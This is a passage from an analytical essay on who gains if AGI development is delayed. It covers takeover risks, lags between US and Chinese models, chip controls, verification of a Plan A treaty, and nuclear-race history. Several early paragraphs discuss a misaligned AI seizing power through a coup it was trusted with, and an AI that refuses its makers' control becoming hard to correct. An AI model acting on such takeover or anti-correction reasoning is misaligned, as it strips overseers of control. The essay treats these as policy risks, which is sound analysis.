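A developer that is good at controlling its AI may not be the one that would use that control well. Choosing between a safer developer and a more trustworthy one requires judging how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover.

A human takeover and an AI takeover may be hard to separate. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about an 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, mentions two common complaints about the distinction. The first is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI seeking power, so it might not be clear at the time which was in charge. The second is that most of the value of the future would be lost either way.

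One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if AI helped somebody take over a country and then handed over the power, that would be evidence that alignment had worked. But anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI with the means to seize power, and can't easily have other people supervise it at the same time. That would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, so a reckless coup attempt raises the risk of AI takeover as well as human takeover.

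One reason to prefer a human ruler to a misaligned AI is that almost any human cares about some other people, and a dictator with superintelligence could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. A dictator might also have a change of heart, whereas a misaligned AI might kill everyone and fill the universe with something worthless. But the people most likely to seize absolute power are not typical humans. Some past dictators have been vindictive or cruel, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to make people suffer. Most people would probably still rate a human takeover as less bad on average, but worse in the worst case.

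Suppose that an AI takeover is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1. Developer A has an 80 percent chance of keeping control of its AI. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that a few people seize power. Developer B is more trustworthy, so for B that chance is only 5 percent. How much less likely than A could B be to keep control of its AI and still be the better choice?

| Value of rule by a few | Safety worth giving up to have B lead |
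|---|---|
| 1 (as good as any other future) | None |
| 0.5 | 6 percentage points |
| 0 (as bad as an AI takeover) | 13 points |
| −1 (far worse) | 27 points |

If rule by a few is half as good as a good future, safety matters much more than trustworthiness, so a delay should not give the lead to a careless developer. For people who fear permanent tyranny more than extinction, the leader's trustworthiness can matter more than a large difference in safety.

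An AI that refuses to serve anyone's coup, even its makers', is also harder for them to correct. If it is strong enough to stop any human from taking power, people have in a sense already given power to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that AI companies have no good alternative to letting AI take charge. The alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would quickly collapse. He knows of only one way to avoid a handover that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. That makes a long delay more attractive, whoever is ahead.

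However, the danger of a human takeover is seldom a reason to do less safety work. By nonplus's estimate, each 10 points added to the chance of solving alignment would add about 2.3 points to the chance of rule by a few and 7.7 points to the chance of avoiding both kinds of takeover. That would be a worse outcome on balance only for someone who rates rule by a few below about −3.3 on the scale above.

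## Who would be ahead after a delay?

A delay changes who builds AGI first only if the delay is long compared with the gaps between the competitors. In late 2026 the best American models were probably about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the leading American companies were a couple of months apart. Both figures are rough, and a delay would change how fast the followers move.

### How far apart the developers are

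Researchers measure a follower's lag from test scores by finding the first leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's model and counting the time between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI uses its own capabilities index to compare Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and has published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

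| Follower | Source | Lag behind the best American or closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |

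The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the last two rows are also evidence about China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind in December. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because Moonshot hadn't released anything better.

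DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results, and some of them are private. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a public set of contest math problems, close to the 100 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a private test of rewriting programs in other languages it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78.

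An American agency might want to find a large American lead, so it helps that *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and the answers can leak into training data, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

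Gaps in percent, such as the one Qi cited, are much less useful. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 percent the lowest on record. But every good model scores near the top on an easy test, so a small difference can represent many months of work. The research firm SemiAnalysis addresses this by using different tests for different periods and setting the best score in each period to 100.

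American companies are closer together. Applying Raschka's method to Epoch's scores from spring 2026 puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 eight weeks behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta's Muse Spark about nine weeks behind the first models to reach its score, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. First place passed from OpenAI to Google and back between 5 February and 5 March. The best models from all four companies were within about four points of each other, but the margin of error on each score spans about ten points, so their order was close to random. By December, Anthropic led on the index Raschka uses.

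### What companies keep to themselves

All of these lags start from a model's release, but the models that would build AGI may never be released. Outsiders don't know how long companies in either country keep their best models private, but if American companies do so for four months and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of three months is really six.

One withheld model gives some idea of the difference. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but CAISI tested it. On a test of building software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, the best public American models scored about 40 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a public Anthropic model released four months earlier, but GLM-5.2 was much further behind Mythos Preview.

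The gap may be different for each dangerous capability. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complex exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer lag for the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The two estimates differ by only a month or two. By either one, an American company that withholds a dangerous hacking model gives defenders about half a year before something similar is free to download.

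### What moves the gap

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). That comparison leaves out the state money and subsidized computing that Chinese companies also get. Still, that much extra spending should buy more than a few months' lead, unless followers get much of what the leaders pay for.

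**Computing power** is where the United States has the most control. Chinese companies have been getting around chip export limits by renting American chips in other countries, and rented Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In November the US Commerce Department moved to close this loophole. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data center will need a license if the center provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Insiders say that Z.ai now aims to release its next model at the end of the year instead of November, and that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses foreign computing altogether, they say, the time between its top models could grow from six months to twelve or more.

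Smuggling gets around export controls more directly. A limit on rented computing does not affect chips already inside China, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Smuggled chips would matter even more under a treaty, because they are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to locate chips.

**Distillation**, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower skip some of the leader's work. The House committees say that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fake accounts to collect these outputs, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on them. The committees have a reason to stress this because they want tougher measures, but uneven test results offer some support. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. Yet in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber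 Capabilities* (2026), it failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible, since a model can't learn from answers that American safeguards block, but Moonshot may also have trained it less on hacking.

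A long halt makes theft more likely, because rivals have more time to steal the leader's best model. Without better security, a pause could end with a rival having a copy of the model that its developer thought too dangerous to improve. Published research also helps rivals catch up, but more slowly, and it helps domestic rivals as much as foreign ones.

**AI's own contribution to research** should favor whoever has the best models, and METR's evidence suggests that this contribution is already large at Anthropic. A company that stops training new models but still uses its existing ones for research keeps most of this advantage. But the leaders aren't clearly extending their lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, puts open models about 4.4 months behind. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and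 every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months without anyone slowing down, but the trends may well not hold. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training directly on users' feedback, and argues that the long-run gap depends more on money than on ability.

### How much would an American halt slow China?

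A follower that learns from the leader will probably slow down when the leader does, but not immediately. A Chinese company six months behind still has six months' worth of better American models to learn from, so it can catch up at nearly its usual speed. It loses the leader's help only when it tries to go further. An American halt would slow China sooner if it came with tighter limits on access to existing models.

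A complete American halt might slow Chinese developers by about a quarter, though this is a rough guess and anything from a tenth to a half is possible. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the lag grew from six months to nine over a year, Chinese developers would be moving at three-quarters of the American pace. Part of that slowdown would come from having fewer chips, so the loss of distillation alone would slow them by less than a quarter. But a complete American halt would also deprive them of new published ideas and new products to learn from, which could bring the total slowdown back to about a quarter.

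For a country that wants to stay ahead, the longest possible halt is its lead divided by the rival's speed during the halt (as a fraction of normal speed). With a six-month lead, that gives these limits:

| Rival's speed during the halt | Longest halt that keeps first place |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
| 75% | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months |

The worst forecast for Moonshot implies that it would progress at roughly half speed, if each of its new models is as big an advance as before. Strict chip controls could therefore double the time available for a unilateral delay. On these estimates, learning from the leader matters less, and only to the extent that the leader can prevent it.

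### Three delays from the same starting point

In this example, unlike the one at the start, developers can learn from each other. American company A is two months ahead of American company B and six months ahead of Chinese company C. The stoppage lasts a year, and C progresses at three-quarters of its normal speed when it has no American model left to learn from.

| Who stops for a year | Order of A and B afterwards | C compared with the American leader |
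|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A ahead by 2 months | 6 months behind |
| A alone | B ahead by 10 months | 4 months behind |
| A and B, while C can still learn from their models | A ahead by 2 months | 4.5 months ahead |
| A and B, with their models closed to C | A ahead by 2 months | 3 months ahead |
| All three, each where it is now | A ahead by 2 months | 6 months behind |
| All three, once they reach A's present level | Level | Level |

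When **one company slows**, B gains most. American companies have recently been only eight or nine weeks apart, so the leader would probably lose first place if it stopped for even three months, and it might lose customers and staff too. China gains little, because B's models are nearly as good as A's and C can learn from B's instead.

When **all American companies slow** for a year, C ends up ahead even without access to their models, because a six-month lead allows a delay of only eight months. C might not stay ahead. If A and B kept buying chips during the halt, they would restart with more computing power and could regain some of the lost time.

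When **everyone slows**, who ends up ahead depends on whether the rule freezes developers in place or sets a ceiling. A freeze protects the leading companies, which keep the best products without risk of being overtaken and continue to collect revenue and user feedback that help them when training resumes. This is the serious version of Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. A ceiling helps the companies behind, because they can continue at full speed until they reach it. After six months, C's models would be as good as A's, and A would have to compete on price. A limit that applies only to the most capable models works as a ceiling, even if it is called a freeze.

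The worry about incumbents is therefore a good reason to look closely at a rule's design, but a weak objection to delay itself. The objection is stronger when the leading companies write the rule, because they would benefit from a freeze, from requirements that small competitors can't afford, and from a threshold that rises whenever a rival approaches it.

### The plans in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a delay meant to leave no one ahead. In this scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They delay it until 2040, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Both governments also accept what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction",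 in which each can destroy the other's AI chips.

AI keeps advancing during the delay. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed co-author, explains the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries set the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI as capable as the best human experts and keep it inside guarded data centers while it works on alignment. Around 2040, once they are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence follows.

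China has reason to agree because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. America would give up its lead, and its companies would give up their secrets. In return, neither country would have to win a race that the AI Futures Project expects to end badly for everyone.

The scenario compares Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond:

- **Plan B** is the one Lifland falls back on if talks with China fail: go as slowly as possible without losing. How slowly that is depends on China's speed as well as the American lead. If chip controls held China to half speed for two years, the United States could afford 18 months of delay in that time: the six months it started with and the twelve that China lost.
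- **Plan C** relies on the leading company. In a 2025 version of the scheme by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's co-authors, that company spends its own lead on safety, with little help from the government. Its domestic rivals benefit first.
- **Plan D**, in Greenblatt's version, is what remains when the leading company won't do that either. A few concerned employees try to make the system safer while the race continues, so the ranking hardly changes.
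- **Plan S** is the most drastic. One reader compared it to the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. A shutdown in one country would hand the lead to others, and a worldwide one would leave nobody to lead.

The AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast, and considers it "plausible enough to aim for". It is far more pessimistic about the alternatives. It thinks companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and it doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally. It doesn't expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues. It therefore gives little weight to losing an American lead, because it thinks nobody would use that lead well.

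### Verification and covert projects

A secret project with a few thousand chips can't keep up in a race against companies that have hundreds of times more, but during a coordinated delay it may be the only project still making progress. An agreement that nobody can verify therefore favors whichever side is more willing to cheat, and the advantage of cheating grows the longer the agreement lasts.

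Plan A is meant to solve this by tracking chips. Few companies can design or make chips, and nearly all of these companies are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two countries. The two governments would tell the companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they did. Big data centers are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and sales records would help inspectors find most of the remaining chips. All the chips found would then go to data centers that the other side could audit, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, and thinks a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

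The table shows how long a country would take to get from the agreed ceiling to a decisive advantage using only a hidden share of its chips, if using all of them would take two months. The two-month figure is only illustrative.

| Share of chips hidden | If algorithms don't improve | If algorithms become twice as efficient every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5% | 11 years | 3.1 years |
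| 5% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

Better algorithms shorten the safe period far more than a few extra hidden chips do. This is a problem for a plan that makes research public, since a covert project can read everything the honest ones discover. But publication also helps enforcement, because it lets each government judge how much a hidden project could do with a given number of chips. Alexander accepts that improving technology limits how long the deal can last. Once a university's computers are enough to train dangerous AI, inspectors can't hope to find every project.

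Inspectors don't have to find a covert project immediately, though. If a project uses 1.5 percent of a country's chips for two years before inspectors discover it, a rival with as many chips as that country could repeat the work in about 11 days by using all of them, as long as the cheater hasn't made a secret breakthrough. Verification can preserve a tie even when it misses a few chips, if the honest side learns of the cheating well before the project succeeds and can restart quickly.

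A deal could also collapse without anyone cheating, as arms control treaties have. The countries would then start racing from a tie, which is when teams take the fewest precautions in *Racing to the Precipice*. With research public, neither would have better ideas, so the country with more chips would have the advantage, and the deal's limits on chip ownership would largely decide which country that is. The threat each country poses to the other's data centers is meant to discourage such a race, but it could also tempt a government to strike first.

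### Would either side agree?

Plan A assumes that the American government consistently makes good decisions, and that only its rivals behave as they naturally would. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement found this the weakest part. The scenario requires leaders to believe by about 2028 that superintelligence is a real prospect, and that AI policy can't be separated from policy toward China. The reader also asked why the government never takes over the AI companies, even though a takeover might be popular and existing law may allow it. The reader argued that leaders who believed in superintelligence wouldn't leave it in private hands, and that leaders who didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China.

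Governments could closely supervise AI companies without taking them over, as they do with private companies that build fighter jets and handle nuclear material. But a takeover is likely enough to include in the comparison. It would combine the American companies' chips and staff, so it would no longer matter which company was ahead. The United States might also gain a longer lead just before it was supposed to give that lead up.

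It is just as uncertain whether China would agree to a ceiling on the most advanced models. If its policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, as Kyle Chan told the House select committee, they would give up little by accepting one, but they may see no reason to let American inspectors into their data centers to check compliance.

If the new chip rules push China from six months behind to nine, an enforced tie becomes more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington. If Chinese models keep getting closer instead, Washington loses less by agreeing to a tie, but Beijing may decide it can catch up without a treaty.

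## What happened when technological leadership changed hands before?

Nobody has ever delayed AGI, so forecasts of who would gain from a delay rest on models and guesswork. But governments and companies have lost technological leads before, and have sometimes given them up deliberately. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons, because several governments tried to build them and historians have since read many of the files.

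### Britain's year in front

In 1941 Britain was closer than any other country to knowing how to build an atomic bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. In July 1941 a government committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, could be ready in about two years. By September Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had agreed to build one. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire the bomb.

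A slow and poorly funded committee ran the American atomic bomb effort. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that its head filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, and that the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The Americans had worked for two years without considering that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them.

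When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project that year, the British weren't keen, because they thought they were ahead and worried about American secrecy. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned that whoever had a plant for enriching uranium "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world". However much he trusted the United States, he didn't want it to gain a decisive strategic advantage that would leave Britain at its mercy.

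Britain's lead on the atomic bomb lasted only about a year, because it was a lead in theory and the next stage needed factories. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the three years before. In 1942 Britain didn't have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset", and he was right, as the Americans now saw little reason to include the British in their project. Stafford and Trager's model predicts this outcome for a leader that waits too long to bargain.

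The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 brought British scientists into America's Manhattan Project and barred either country from using the bomb without the other's consent. The partnership ended after the war. In August 1946, the McMahon Act made passing on American nuclear secrets a crime punishable by death, with no exception for Britain. A later deal removed Britain's right to be consulted about using the bomb.

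In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, and within a month the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain then built a hydrogen bomb too, partly to deter the Soviet Union and partly to have some influence over the Americans. The United States did not agree to share nuclear information again until 1958, according to the Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017).

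Bevin must have thought an American monopoly far better than a Soviet one. In the expected-value model, his *u* for an American-led world was probably close to 1. He still wanted a British bomb, partly for prestige, with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". An ally may therefore join a race even if it trusts the leader's values, especially if the leader has just shut it out.

### The German lead that didn't exist

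British and American scientists worried far more about Germany than about each other. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and many people thought Germany might be up to two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. James Conant, one of Roosevelt's science advisers, said in September 1941 that if anyone was going to make an atomic weapon, "we must do it first".

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb program. Its nuclear research during the war cost about 10 million marks, or half a percent of what it spent on the V-2 rocket. No German physicist produced anything like Frisch and Peierls's calculation, so officials had no basis for deciding whether to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started a determined project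 by about the middle of 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project formally began.

Some of this was knowable at the time. In the first years of the war, Peierls read German physics journals and was reassured to see that the leading scientists were still publishing on other subjects. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but the Americans didn't accept this. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, noticed a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that the ignorance might be faked. The matter was settled only in November 1944, when an American mission seized documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, noted that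 this was eight months before the first American test.

The Manhattan Project came to have purposes other than beating Germany to the bomb. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that American officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target by May 1943, without telling the scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project only to prevent a German monopoly. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear that there would be no German bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

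Hardly anyone else left. Rotblat later found that many colleagues had stayed to see whether the theory worked. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become too expensive to stop.

Einstein came to regret his part in the race to build the atomic bomb, but Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew, because a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible. That seems right for 1941. It is harder to defend how little people did to check whether the race was real, and their lack of any plan for what to do if it wasn't. AI developers who say they are racing only because of a worse rival should expect to find it just as hard to stop.

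It is unclear how much the supposed race sped up the atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, suggests perhaps a decade, and speculates that international control would have been more likely to succeed if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests a delay of only several years, after which several countries would probably have built the bomb at about the same time. A decade looks too long, since Britain had already decided to build a bomb and the Soviet Union had a small program by 1943. If the shorter estimate is right, restraint would have replaced an American monopoly with a close race, which might have been more dangerous.

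The race also affected safety. In 1942 some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the scientific leaders, remembered thinking it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. New calculations convinced the physicists, correctly, that it couldn't happen, but wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. Ord points out that in 1954 the same laboratory misjudged how one kind of lithium would behave and set off a bomb three times as powerful as predicted.

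Americans later made similar mistakes about the Soviet Union. According to *Are you really in a race?*, intelligence agencies predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and in 1961 found that it had about forty while the Soviet Union had four. A few years earlier, a supposed gap in bombers had helped to justify an American fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 of the bombers in question, and they couldn't reach the mainland United States.

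### Four years of monopoly

It is just as easy to underestimate a rival as to overestimate one. Houghton notes in a doctoral dissertation that American intelligence believed Germany was well ahead in building an atomic bomb, then underestimated the Soviet program by almost four years. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still reported that the most probable date for one was the middle of 1953.

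*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that analysts judged Soviet progress toward a bomb by the country's shortage of high-grade uranium and by the Western export controls that limited its equipment. Both constraints were real, but neither slowed the program as much as the analysts thought. In 1947 an informant at a German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States made at most five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, but the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over this evidence. A government that measures its AI lead by how few chips its rival is supposed to have could make the same error.

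Spies also shortened the American lead. The Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941, about as early as American scientists did, and eventually collected perhaps 10,000 pages. Historians often estimate that the espionage saved it one to two years. Without the spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Ord concludes that even a developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's should expect its key ideas to leak within two months to two years, so it can't count on using its lead for safety work at the end.

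The United States did not turn its monopoly on nuclear weapons into lasting control. The mathematician John von Neumann favored bombing the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that this was never going to happen. The United States also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Building the first bomb had not immediately given it an arsenal, and whoever builds the first AGI could likewise be unable to run many copies if the necessary chips are scarce.

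The monopoly might still have been useful in negotiations. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and invite the Soviets into a system of international control. Roosevelt was sympathetic at first, but Churchill rejected the idea and talked him out of it. Ord thinks they would have lost little by making the offer, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. Nobody knows whether it would have prevented the arms race.

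In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium mining, enrichment and all other dangerous nuclear work. Once the agency was operating, the United States would scrap its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. Neither side accepted the other's sequence, and the talks failed. Historians disagree about whether Stalin's distrust or a lack of real American interest was more to blame.

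The Baruch Plan would have preserved the American lead in nuclear weapons at first and promised to end it later. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop short of building a bomb while the United States kept several. *AI 2040*'s Plan A seems designed to avoid this problem, since it lets China catch up early in the deal.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led to an argument over whether to delay building the hydrogen bomb, even though a rival might build it first. The hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build it. Six of the eight members present said that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi,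 wanted to ask other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. Nobody had a design that worked until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the CIA's historians called this gap "a scant nine months." But most of the energy in the Soviet test came from fission. The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955, so the American lead was either nine months or three years, depending on whether the 1953 bomb counts as a hydrogen bomb.

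The next table gives each country's delay behind the United States, using the dates Ord lists.

| Country | Fission bomb (US: 1945) | Fusion bomb (US: 1952) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 years | 1 year (3 years for a true hydrogen bomb) |
| Britain | 7 years | 5 years |
| France | 15 years | 16 years |
| China | 19 years | 15 years |

China tested its first fission bomb four years after France but its first fusion bomb a year before France. The order among countries behind the leader can also change from one stage of a technology to the next.

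Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb would have done the United States little harm, even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. The Americans would have learned of the Soviet program from its 1953 test. They could have started then and had a hydrogen bomb at around the same time as the Soviets or not long after. Meanwhile, their fission bombs would have been an adequate deterrent. These could have included a design of about 500 kilotons, which they tested in November 1952.

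The dates support him. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had begun in August 1953 and taken just as long, they would have tested in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union's first true hydrogen bomb. The delay would have given them more than three years to see whether a mutual ban was possible.

There are also good arguments for Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and tried to exploit it. So the chance of a mutual ban was probably small, at least until Stalin died. In 1950 Truman also had no reason to trust a forecast that assumed the United States would notice Soviet progress in time, because his intelligence agencies had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet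 atomic bomb by almost four years. And the six-month gap seems short only in hindsight. If the Soviet Union had been the only country with the hydrogen bomb, it might have become bolder, and America's allies might have lost confidence.

York's case is the best historical argument for a unilateral delay, but it depends on conditions that AI may not meet. The United States already had another weapon that could deter attack, and having a hydrogen bomb didn't help the Soviet Union invent the next weapon faster. The 1953 test was impossible to hide, but a developer could train a far more capable AI without anyone outside noticing. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, starting six months late could leave a country much further behind than the United States would have been in 1956.

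### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its lead in biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them, and the country destroyed its stocks and closed the program. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or keeping such weapons but has no inspection system. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders did this because they believed the United States was ahead in fields such as genetics and assumed it would cheat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

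This example is discouraging for anyone who hopes that stopping first will persuade a rival. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI partly to show China that it is serious. Nixon took a serious step by closing a real program, and Moscow still didn't believe he had done it. Inspections might have helped. Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of an American pause that they can't check.

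Unilateral restraint on biological weapons did little to weaken the United States militarily. It had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. The Soviet Union got no obvious political advantage from its lead, partly because it couldn't threaten anyone with a program it denied having. The greater harm was to people's safety, especially that of Soviet citizens, because thousands of scientists worked on dangerous germs in secret. But the United States would hardly have made anyone safer by running a second program.

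### Memory chips and the spread of technology

Computing is a closer match for AI than weapons are. American companies invented DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and dominated the market in the 1970s. Japanese companies overtook them in the early 1980s with cheaper chips that had fewer defects. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, left the business in 1985. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies made roughly three-quarters of the world's supply.

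Many Americans thought this was the start of a shift in world power. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. The government negotiated a trade agreement with Japan and helped fund a research consortium, Sematech. In 1989 the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

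Japan lost its lead in memory chips to South Korea, where Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s. Japan's last big DRAM producer, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012. American companies had moved into microprocessors, chip design and software, which turned out to be more profitable. The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement may have helped Korean companies more than American ones, because it raised the price of Japanese chips.

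Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, uses Japan's rise as one of three main cases in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the newest industries and collects the profits before others catch up, as the usual theory holds. A general-purpose technology can improve almost every industry, as electricity and computers did. Spreading one takes decades, and the biggest gains often go to a country that didn't make the most famous inventions.

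The theory fits his cases fairly well:

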